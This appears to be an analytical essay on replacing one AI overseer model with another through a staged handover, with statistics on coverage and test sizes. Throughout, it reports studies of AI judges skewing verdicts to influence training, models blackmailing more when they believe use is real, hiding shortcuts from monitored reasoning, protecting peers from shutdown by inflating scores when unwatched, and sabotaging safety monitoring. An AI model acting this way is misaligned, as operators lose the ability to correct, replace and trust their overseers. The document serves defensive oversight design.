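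These commitments might weaken a model's motive to resist, but there seems to be no published test of this. They also wouldn't address GPT-4.1's apparent objection to its successor's goals. Storing an old overseer's weights is not enough to keep it ready to return to work.

### Skewed verdicts

An overseer that wanted to influence events could give a false verdict, without needing blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges give false verdicts when they dislike what an honest verdict will lead to.

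The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help run a mass surveillance system. They had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt included a statement that the developer would train future models to avoid behaviour with that label. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%.

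When the prompt said instead that the developer would train models away from behaviour labelled "compliant", the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct labels were the same, so the stated use of the labels had affected the verdicts. Four judges from other developers were wrong in only 1% to 14% of calls under the original prompt. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the comparison between developers isn't fair.

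A stricter rubric cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%. In another 75.6% of calls it gave no valid label, mostly because it refused. A missing label is better than a wrong one because the operator can see the failure. Lynch and colleagues also tried adding an option to decline to the original rubric. Claude judges mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls.

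None of these judges faced replacement, but a handover could put an outgoing overseer in a similar position if its grades helped train its successor. The operator can leave the purpose of the grades out of the prompt, which should help but may not be enough. Mythos Preview was still wrong in 27.8% of calls when no consequence was stated, although the reasoning the researchers inspected usually relied on loopholes in the rubric and didn't mention what the label would be used for.

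The experiment also suggests a check that takes little effort. The operator has the overseer judge the same anchor cases twice, with opposite statements about what will happen as a result of its verdicts. If the verdicts change more than they do when the overseer just repeats the cases, the stated consequences are influencing it.

### An overseer on trial

Models sometimes behave better when they think someone is testing them. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 21 of the 324 it said were tests (6.5%) and in 59 of the 107 it said were real (55.1%). A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so these figures don't prove that its belief caused the difference.

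Lynch and colleagues cite more direct evidence from work on a model's internal activity. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so its perfect score seems to have depended partly on recognising the test.

Like Claude Mythos 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro often considers whether it is in a test. It raised the possibility in 12 of 20 runs of a scenario that Lynch and colleagues used to study sabotage, while models from other developers did so in no more than two of 20. These counts include only what a model wrote down. A model might be able to tell a test from real use without remarking on it, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines models' ability to make the distinction as well as their tendency to do so.

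Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, describes tests that give models a chance to pursue a hidden goal while they work on real software. Models that recognised the test usually didn't pursue the goal, but some still did.

Developers could also make it harder to see when a model recognises a test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If a developer penalised a new overseer for writing that it might be in a test, the overseer could likewise learn to leave the thought out.

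A shadow run is less exposed to this problem than a staged test. The software decides what to do with a verdict after the model has given it, so the operator can send the model the same kind of input during the trial and afterwards. A model with no memory between cases can't tell the two periods apart unless there is a clue, such as a date or a note about the trial, in the input or somewhere else the model may be able to look. OpenAI's reviewer, for example, can run read-only checks, so it could find a rollout plan stored with the code.

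Planted harmful actions have to supply most of the evidence about misses, but they are also the cases a model is most likely to recognise as tests. Suppose a new overseer catches 98% of the harmful actions it takes for tests and 80% of the others. If it recognises nine out of ten planted actions, it will score about 96% in the trial but catch 80% in real use. If it recognises only half, it will score 89%, which is still too high but less misleading. Copies of real incidents, changed as little as possible, should be harder to recognise than invented ones.

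This example assumes that an overseer becomes more vigilant when it suspects a test. That is plausible, but the experiments above measured whether models themselves misbehaved, not how carefully they watched others.

### Would one overseer protect the other?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. Some introduced errors into their work or interfered with the other model's shutdown.

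In one set-up, which resembles a handover, a model had to grade another model that would be shut down if its score was too low. Fortune (2026) reports that some graders inflated the scores to keep the other model above the threshold. In some cases a grader pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, then altered the scores when it thought they weren't. An operator who only spot-checked the grading openly would miss this.

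The reason for this protection is unclear. A later Fortune article (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The relationship between the models mattered, at least for Gemini 3 Flash. According to The Slop, it interfered with shutdown 35% of the time for a model it had clashed with, and nearly always for one it trusted.

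An outgoing overseer that had to grade its successor might raise the grade to protect the other model or lower it to keep its own job, and it is hard to predict which. To do either, it would need to know whose work it was grading and what the grade would be used to decide. The operator can withhold both facts by mixing the successor's verdicts with verdicts from people and other models, without naming the source or mentioning a replacement.

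Sympathy with the agent under review may be a bigger danger than sympathy between overseers. Lynch and colleagues also had models audit another model over a whole conversation and label its conduct. When an honest label would have trained away a refusal, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. If an outgoing and an incoming Claude overseer both approved of what an agent had done, both might let it through, much as two overseers can miss the same case without any motive.

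Other tests were less worrying. Lynch and colleagues ran the sabotage scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and ten models never interfered secretly. Kimi K2.6 did so once and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11 times, though the researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini. Many of the others stopped or changed the work without permission but told the team. An overseer that openly objected to its replacement would be inconvenient, but the operator could overrule it.

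Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, also did well. Dragan and Popa report that it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These tests differed from those that Lynch and colleagues ran, so they don't show that Argon is safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon might also have resisted the temptation because it recognised that it was being tested. But the result counts against the idea that any capable model will undermine oversight when it gets the chance.

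### How much applies to a narrow reviewer?

The blackmail experiments are weak evidence about how a reviewer such as OpenAI's would behave. "Alex" knew when it would be replaced, had compromising information about the person responsible and could send email. OpenAI's reviewer has nobody to threaten and normally no information about its own future. Its job is also to apply a written policy rather than pursue a goal of its own. That probably makes scheming less likely, since *AutoHoney* found that having a goal mattered more than what the goal was. Even a goal as trivial as promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming.

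The mislabelling experiments are harder to dismiss. The judges in them had no tools and no long history with a company, and most gave one answer to one prompt, as a narrow reviewer does. A reviewer with limited powers can therefore still skew a verdict, and keeping it from knowing what the verdict will lead to is a better safeguard than limiting its powers.

A simple, direct test would be to give a working reviewer the same set of harmful and harmless actions, with and without news of its replacement, and compare the verdicts. Existing tests only approximate this. UK AISI, for example, examines whether models sabotage safety research that includes adjusting the behaviour of hypothetical future models, but those models do the research themselves rather than review someone else's actions.

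Until someone runs such a test, keeping the reviewer uninformed is a sensible precaution, though it is hard to maintain at a company that uses AI agents to build its overseers. OpenAI replaced "gpt-5.4" with "codex-auto-review" in its software through an ordinary code change, which an agent could have written and an overseer could have reviewed. An outgoing overseer asked to approve a change like that would learn of its replacement from the request, so a person should review it instead.

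## How would a phased handover be scheduled?

Nobody seems to have published a timetable for passing an oversight role from one AI model to another. The five-stage schedule below is new, and no operator has tried it. Most of its parts are ordinary engineering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends much the same order for replacing a live controller with a learned one: tests on stored cases, a shadow run, a small share of live work, and full use only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the procedure for switching back. The schedule adds a deadline for each stage and a rule for whose verdict counts during it.

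### Five stages

The dates are counted from the start of the shadow run. The first four stages fit within 60 days, the minimum notice Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises before a publicly released model is withdrawn. The thresholds are starting points for an operator to adjust.

| Stage | Whose verdict binds | Test for moving on | Trigger for going back | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | The old overseer's | The new one passes the anchor audit and catches planted harm at most 5 points less often than the old one, for each kind of harm | It fails a test: repair or reject it | Day 14 |
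| 2. Added alarms | The old one's; people read the new one's objections | The new one raises at most twice as many false alarms as the old one, and people keep up with them | Alarms lie unread for more than a day: stage 1 | Day 21 |
| 3. Double cover | Either can block | Two weeks with both reading everything, and a successful rehearsal of the way back | Agents stop for help more than twice as often as before: stage 2 | Day 42 |
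| 4. Sampling | The new one's, but either can block irreversible actions | The old one finds no serious harm that the new one approved | One such finding: stage 3 | Day 56 |
| 5. Reserve | The new one's | None | A serious miss: stage 3 | The old model's shutdown, or the next handover |

The shadow run starts with a check that the software can read the new overseer's verdicts. When Verint replaced the model in its question-answering system, Casey and colleagues had to drop two OpenAI models that couldn't keep to the required output format. Qwen3-32B, the model they eventually chose, kept to it only after they added examples to the prompt. An overseer that couldn't keep to the format would leave some actions without a verdict. The anchor audit and the planted harmful actions come next. Neither overseer sees the other's verdicts.

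*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out rules for deciding whether an agent should keep a change it has made to itself. The same rules suit a new overseer. The candidate must be frozen before anyone draws the test cases. It must beat the current version on at least one goal chosen beforehand, and it must not fall more than a stated margin below a fixed reference version on any protected ability. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, not on a working agent.

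Because the candidate is frozen, rewording the new overseer's prompt after seeing the results creates a new candidate, which needs cases that played no part in the rewording. An operator with only one batch of planted cases would have to stop and write another, which could easily use up the fortnight. It is better to write two or three batches at the outset.

In stage 2, a person reads the new overseer's objections after the event. Neither its objections nor its approvals affect which actions go ahead, so any action the old overseer blocks stays blocked. This stage shows whether the objections make sense and whether anyone has time to deal with them, which a shadow run can't show.

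In stage 3, the operator gives the new overseer the power to block and can extend that power over a few days. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Best Practices* describes how LinkedIn starts a release with one-day steps to 1%, 5% and 10% of users. These steps are meant to catch obvious faults, so LinkedIn doesn't wait for statistically significant results. An operator could likewise let the new overseer block in a growing share of agent sessions while the old overseer continues to read all of them. Stage 3 is also a good time to rehearse returning to the old overseer, by switching the new one off for an hour and checking that the old one works alone.

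In stage 4, the old overseer loses its veto over most actions and reads a shrinking random sample of them afterward. It keeps its veto over actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending private data to a stranger. In stage 5, it reads no more actions, but the operator keeps the old overseer's prompt, settings and surrounding software, and runs it on the anchor set once a month to check that it still works. If the operator restores it, the rollback can't reverse what an agent has already done to the outside world, as Lonkar points out.

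Advancing the handover to the next stage requires evidence, but a well-founded suspicion should be enough to move it back. If the candidate hasn't passed by a stage's end date, a named person has to reject it or grant a single extension, with a reason in writing, and doing nothing should count as rejection. Without this rule, the deadline could become a reason to promote an overseer that hasn't passed.

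The operator should make all these changes in the software that handles the verdicts and leave both overseers' prompts unchanged. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study by Kudum and colleagues in which four AI reviewers estimated the chance that a proposed code change would fail. When the prompt said that wrongly accepting a change was ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the average estimate of one reviewer, GPT-5.5 in Codex, moved by 9.6 percentage points, even though the code changes and evidence were the same. An overseer that read "your objections are only advisory this week" might shift in a similar way, and the operator would then be testing an overseer that judged differently in each stage.

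Kudum and colleagues suggest that the model should only estimate the risk, and that ordinary code should compare the estimate with a threshold:

threshold = cost of a wrongful block / (cost of a wrongful approval + cost of a wrongful block)

If a wrongful block and a wrongful approval are treated as equally bad, the code blocks anything with an estimated risk above 50%. If a wrongful approval is treated as ten times as bad, it blocks anything above 9%. An operator could make an overseer stricter during the handover by changing this one number. The reviewers in Codex and Claude Code return "allow" or "block" without a probability, so they would need to be partly redesigned first.

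### Why this is a plateau cross-taper

The schedule follows the order of a plateau cross-taper: the new overseer reads every case, with full power to block, before the old one starts reading fewer. Stage 3 is the plateau. If each overseer catches 90% of harmful actions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, coverage is 90% in the first two stages and 95.4% in stage 3. It returns to 90% in stage 4, except for irreversible actions, which both overseers check until day 56. Coverage never drops below what the old overseer provided alone. The drawback is that the false alarms of both overseers add up, as the side effects of two drugs do.

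The shadow run has no counterpart in medicine. An operator can collect thousands of verdicts from the new overseer before it has any influence. By the plateau, the operator should therefore have far better evidence about the new overseer than a psychiatrist has about the drug being introduced.

An operator could instead split the cases, sending 10% to the new overseer and 90% to the old one, then half to each, and so on. On a graph this looks even more like a cross-taper, with one line falling as the other rises. But each case gets only one reader, so coverage is a weighted average:

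coverage = share to new × coverage of new + share to old × coverage of old

If the old overseer catches 90% and the new one 94%, splitting the work evenly between them catches 92%, and no split catches more than the better overseer would alone. If both read everything and either could block, they would catch at least 94%.

The average can also hide a gap in coverage. Suppose the old overseer always blocks one kind of deletion and the new one always approves it. If 10% of requests go to the new overseer at random, an agent that keeps asking has a 27% chance of reaching it within the three tries that Codex would allow. Assigning whole sessions instead of single requests would reduce this to 10%. Splitting requires few extra resources and shows how the new overseer handles live work, but it doesn't protect coverage during the handover.

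### What is the "dose" of an overseer?

An operator can reduce an overseer's role in several ways, for instance by making its verdicts advisory, giving it less time to reason, or sending it fewer cases. The share of cases it reads is the closest equivalent to the dose a doctor tapers, because it can be set anywhere from 100% down to zero without changing the work the overseer does on each case.

Suppose an agent commits the same kind of harmful act *k* times. The old overseer reads a random share *p* of the agent's actions and recognises the act with probability *d* whenever it reads one. Each act escapes with probability 1 − *pd*, so

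chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − *pd*)ᵏ

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in proposing checks on whether people at AI companies still understand the research their models do. If a quarter of audits would find a failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The table shows what happens for an overseer as that share falls.

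| Share the old overseer reads | One act, *d* = 0.9 | 20 acts, *d* = 0.9 | 20 acts, *d* = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 50% | 45% | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 25% | 23% | 99% | 69% |
| 10% | 9% | 85% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 1% | 17% | 4% |

With 20 acts and a detection rate of 0.9, halving the old overseer's reading from 100% lowers the chance of catching at least one act by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Cutting it from 10% to 5% lowers that chance by 25 points. The curve that relates a drug's dose to its receptor occupancy is also flat at high doses and steep near zero, but the overseer's curve is more extreme. In the paroxetine example, halving the dose from 20 mg lowered occupancy by 13 points. To lower the chance of detection by 20 points at a time, the operator would cut the reading from 100% to 8.6%, then to 5.0%, 2.8%, 1.2% and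 zero. The first cuts can therefore be large and quick. In the two weeks of stage 4, the operator might spend two days at 50%, three at 25%, four at 10% and five at 5%.

A detection rate of 0.9 is too high for the old overseer, though. By stage 4 the new overseer has already blocked whatever it recognised, so the old one can only find what the new one missed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) values audits in the same way. In Anthropic's retest of its classifier, the old version could have caught about 23% of what the new one missed, and the last column uses that rate. At that rate, even cutting the sample from 100% to 50% lowers the chance of catching a repeated harm by 8 points, and a 10% sample would miss the harm more often than not.

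*Who Audits Whom* also multiplies the catch rate by the chance that anyone reports the fault. It assumes, without measuring it, that this chance is between 0.6 and 1, depending on how independent the auditor is. But if the old overseer's findings go into a log that people open once a month, its effective detection rate over two weeks is close to zero.

The formula assumes that each reading is independent of the others. If the old overseer has a blind spot for one kind of act, it will probably miss all 20. Suppose it always recognises nine out of ten kinds of act and never recognises the tenth. A 10% sample then gives a 79% chance of a catch instead of 85%. The curve keeps its shape but can't rise above 90%, much as the occupancy curves of antidepressants level off at around 80%.

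The comparison with receptors fails for a single irreversible act. In the table's second column, halving the share halves the chance of catching the act, and even a small cut lowers it. Catching the act afterward wouldn't restore the database. The schedule therefore keeps the old overseer's veto over irreversible actions in place until day 56, then removes it in one step. Because that step can't be tapered, the evidence about the new overseer has to be strongest for this kind of harm.

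### How long must the overlap last?

If an overseer catches every one of 300 planted harmful actions, the operator can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such actions is below about 1%. When there are no misses, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 299 clean trials for a 1% rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where it sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in the trials had. It warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, and the overseer's true miss rate may likewise be far below 1%.

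Requiring an overseer to miss nothing is a severe test, since one that misses only 0.5% of harmful actions has a 22% chance of catching all 300. The reviewer that OpenAI described in April 2026 missed nearly 10% of its overeagerness cases and would have almost no chance of passing. For most kinds of harm, it makes more sense to check whether the new overseer is worse than the old one, so stage 1 compares the two on the same cases.

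The number of cases needed depends on how often the two overseers disagree. If both miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, they will disagree on about 11% of cases. About 270 cases would then give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new overseer is at most 5 percentage points worse. A 2-point margin would require about 1,700. Lonkar's method would need at least 2,400 cases for the 5-point margin, because it relies on a bound that assumes almost nothing about the scores.

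An operator who tests several kinds of harm needs more cases for each. OpenAI lists four kinds of action that Auto-review should block: sending private data to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security, and destroying things irreversibly. With 270 cases for each kind, a new overseer exactly as good as the old one would pass all four tests only about 41% of the time. Roughly 470 cases for each kind, or nearly 1,900 in all, would raise that to 81%.

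Live traffic can't supply the cases needed for this part of the comparison. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of every 10,000 actions, so 300 denials would take about 430,000 actions. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would wait a little over four days, and one with 5,000 a day would wait 86 days, longer than the whole schedule. Many of the denied actions would also turn out to be harmless, and none would be cases that the old overseer missed. Once somebody has written planted cases, the operator can finish this part in a day or two.

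Even planted cases reveal little about very rare failures. Kaur calculates how well a clean result on 520 test prompts distinguishes a harm rate of one in 1,000 prompts from one in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is very weak evidence, and adding prompts strengthens it only slowly.

Skilled attackers test a system more efficiently than passive testing does. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign would defeat a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, so one failed campaign lowers the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. A passive test at the one-in-1,000 rate would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. An operator worried about rare disasters should therefore spend the testing budget on people who try to get a terrible action past the new overseer.

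Measuring false alarms still requires real actions, but differences are easier to detect here. If the old overseer denies 70 of 100,000 actions and the new one denies 140, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. People also have to read some of the actions that both overseers approved, and they can miss violations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows how to allow for this. If a checker misses half of the violations, it takes 119 clean transcripts, rather than about 60, to rule out a violation rate above 5%. For a 1% rate, the number rises from about 300 to about 600.

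A large operator could meet the statistical requirements in about a week. The schedule takes eight weeks because some problems take time to appear. Weekend jobs and month-end reports don't run every day, and it takes people a while to notice that they have started ignoring an alarm.

A longer overlap isn't always more informative. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a model's work is changing, it keeps changing while engineers compare the old version with the new. This doesn't favor either overseer, because both read the same cases. But if the company moves its agents to a new model in week five, the results from weeks one to four describe agents that no longer exist, and the operator should rerun the planted cases with actions in the new agents' style. The same tension exists in ordinary software, where Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that companies waste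 time and resources if they raise a new version's share of users too slowly and make poor decisions if they raise it too fast.

### If the old model disappears first

Only a developer that runs its own models can decide both when the overlap starts and when it ends. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, with a faster timetable if safety or compliance requires one. Even the six months isn't fully dependable, since OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would retire on 14 January 2027, three months later. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 4.5 60 days' notice, from 23 November to 22 January. Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail.

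An operator who starts the shadow run on the day of such a 60-day notice would finish stage 4 with only four days left to keep the old model in reserve. A single extension would use up those days. The operator should therefore start when a promising successor appears, without waiting for a notice. This is often possible. For example, Claude Code's classifier can still run on the older Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic doesn't plan to retire before 17 February 2027.

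Whether the old overseer is restorable also depends on the operator's access to the model. Anthropic hopes to offer its retired models publicly again at some point, but customers can't use them for now. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. An operator with an open-weight overseer can keep a copy indefinitely. Other operators need a different backup after the shutdown, such as a second model that has already passed stage 1, or people who approve the risky steps.

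If the old model becomes unavailable during stage 3, the new overseer has to work alone from then on, even if it isn't ready. The operator can partly compensate by narrowing what agents may do without approval until the new overseer has passed its remaining tests.

### Delay, false alarms and disputes

The extra computation is modest if the overseer reviews only a small part of the work. In OpenAI's snapshot, double cover would add only 720 reviews per 10,000 actions. The delay can be more annoying. In the first two stages no one has to wait for the new overseer, but in stage 3 an action can run only after both have approved it, so it must wait for the slower verdict. If each overseer independently takes more than ten seconds on 5% of requests, nearly 10% of requests will take that long.

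An operator also has to decide what happens if one overseer doesn't answer in time. Codex distinguishes a timeout from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. During the overlap, it is reasonable to accept the other overseer's verdict alone for a network request, but the software should count these cases because the operator might not otherwise notice that only one overseer reviewed the action. For irreversible actions, the software should wait for both verdicts.

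False alarms matter most when they repeat. A second overseer that occasionally objects to a harmless step disrupts little, because the agent can often find another acceptable way to proceed. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex did so after more than half of the denials at OpenAI. But if the new overseer consistently misreads a routine step, the agent will be denied repeatedly until it reaches the limit on denials and its turn ends. A Codex user can override a denial by approving that exact action for one retry, which is then reviewed again. With two overseers, the retry would have to satisfy both, so both need to see that the user has approved it.

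When the two overseers disagree, the current stage's rule decides what happens to the action, but it doesn't establish which overseer was right. A named person should therefore rule on a sample of the disagreements every day. That person also needs the authority to move the handover back a stage without anyone else's approval. If both overseers block an action for different reasons, the agent should receive both reasons. Otherwise it will fix one fault and be blocked again for the other.

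Blame is harder to settle in advance. If a harmful action gets through in stage 3, both overseers will have approved it, and their teams may each have relied on the other. The old overseer's team may also have stopped maintaining it because it will soon be retired. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping one team responsible for both overseers until day 56 and by applying every policy change to both at the same time.

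### The overlap that never ends

The handover is most likely to fail by stalling, because each day of running both overseers seems to justify another. The old overseer will nearly always catch something the new one missed, as Anthropic's old classifier did. A rule that retires the old overseer only when it has nothing left to contribute would therefore keep it running indefinitely.

Stage 4 therefore requires only that the old overseer find no *serious* harm that the new one approved; small catches don't count. The end dates are meant to prevent stalls, in the spirit of the three-month limit that Freudenreich sets for switching antipsychotics. If a new model arrives every six months, an eight-week handover keeps two overseers running for about a third of the year. A handover that dragged on for six months would still be under way when the next candidate arrived, and the operator would have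 three overseers to compare.

After seeing the results, some operators may decide to keep two overseers permanently. That can be a good decision, but they should make it deliberately, with a budget and a plan for replacing each one. They might also choose a different partner for the new model, since its predecessor is unlikely to be the best at catching what it misses.

### When a direct switch is better

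A compromised overseer shouldn't go through a slow handover. Suppose attackers have found wording that makes the old overseer approve anything. In stages 1 and 2, its approval is enough for an action to run, so following the schedule would let attackers exploit this for up to three weeks. Starting at stage 3 would stop them at once, because the new overseer could block actions the old one approves. If the attackers can also make the old overseer block harmless work, or can see what it reads, the operator should remove it completely.

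The overlap also adds little if the new overseer is much better than the old one. Under double cover, the old one raises the catch rate by the new one's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the old one catches. This gain was about half a percentage point for the human testers in Anthropic's study and nearly 2 points for the old classifier in its retest. An operator can calculate the gain at the end of stage 1 and skip to stage 5 if it is too small to justify the delay and the false alarms. The operator should first check what the extra catches were, since even half a point would be worth keeping if those catches were database deletions.

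Low stakes are another good reason to switch without an overlap. If an overseer reviews only work that people can inspect and undo, a bad week means some repairs, and eight weeks of double review could easily take more work than those repairs. An operator may also be unable to run both overseers, for instance because a customer's contract forbids sending its data to a second company.

Grading for training also calls for a direct switch, but the operator should finish the current training run with the old judge and start the next one with the new. Zhang and Yang found that different versions of a judge use the scale differently. If a stricter judge took over in the middle of a run, the model's scores would drop even though its answers were no worse, and mixing the two judges' grades would reward the same answer differently depending on which judge graded it.

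Most of stage 1 can be done even before a direct switch. Shortly before GPT-5.4 left Codex, Vaughan advised users to check the reviewer's behaviour on the recommended replacement after the removal date. By then, any fault would already have affected live work. An operator who keeps a batch of planted cases ready could run them and the anchor audit in an afternoon before switching. If there isn't time for that before the switch, people can approve the risky steps until the results are in.
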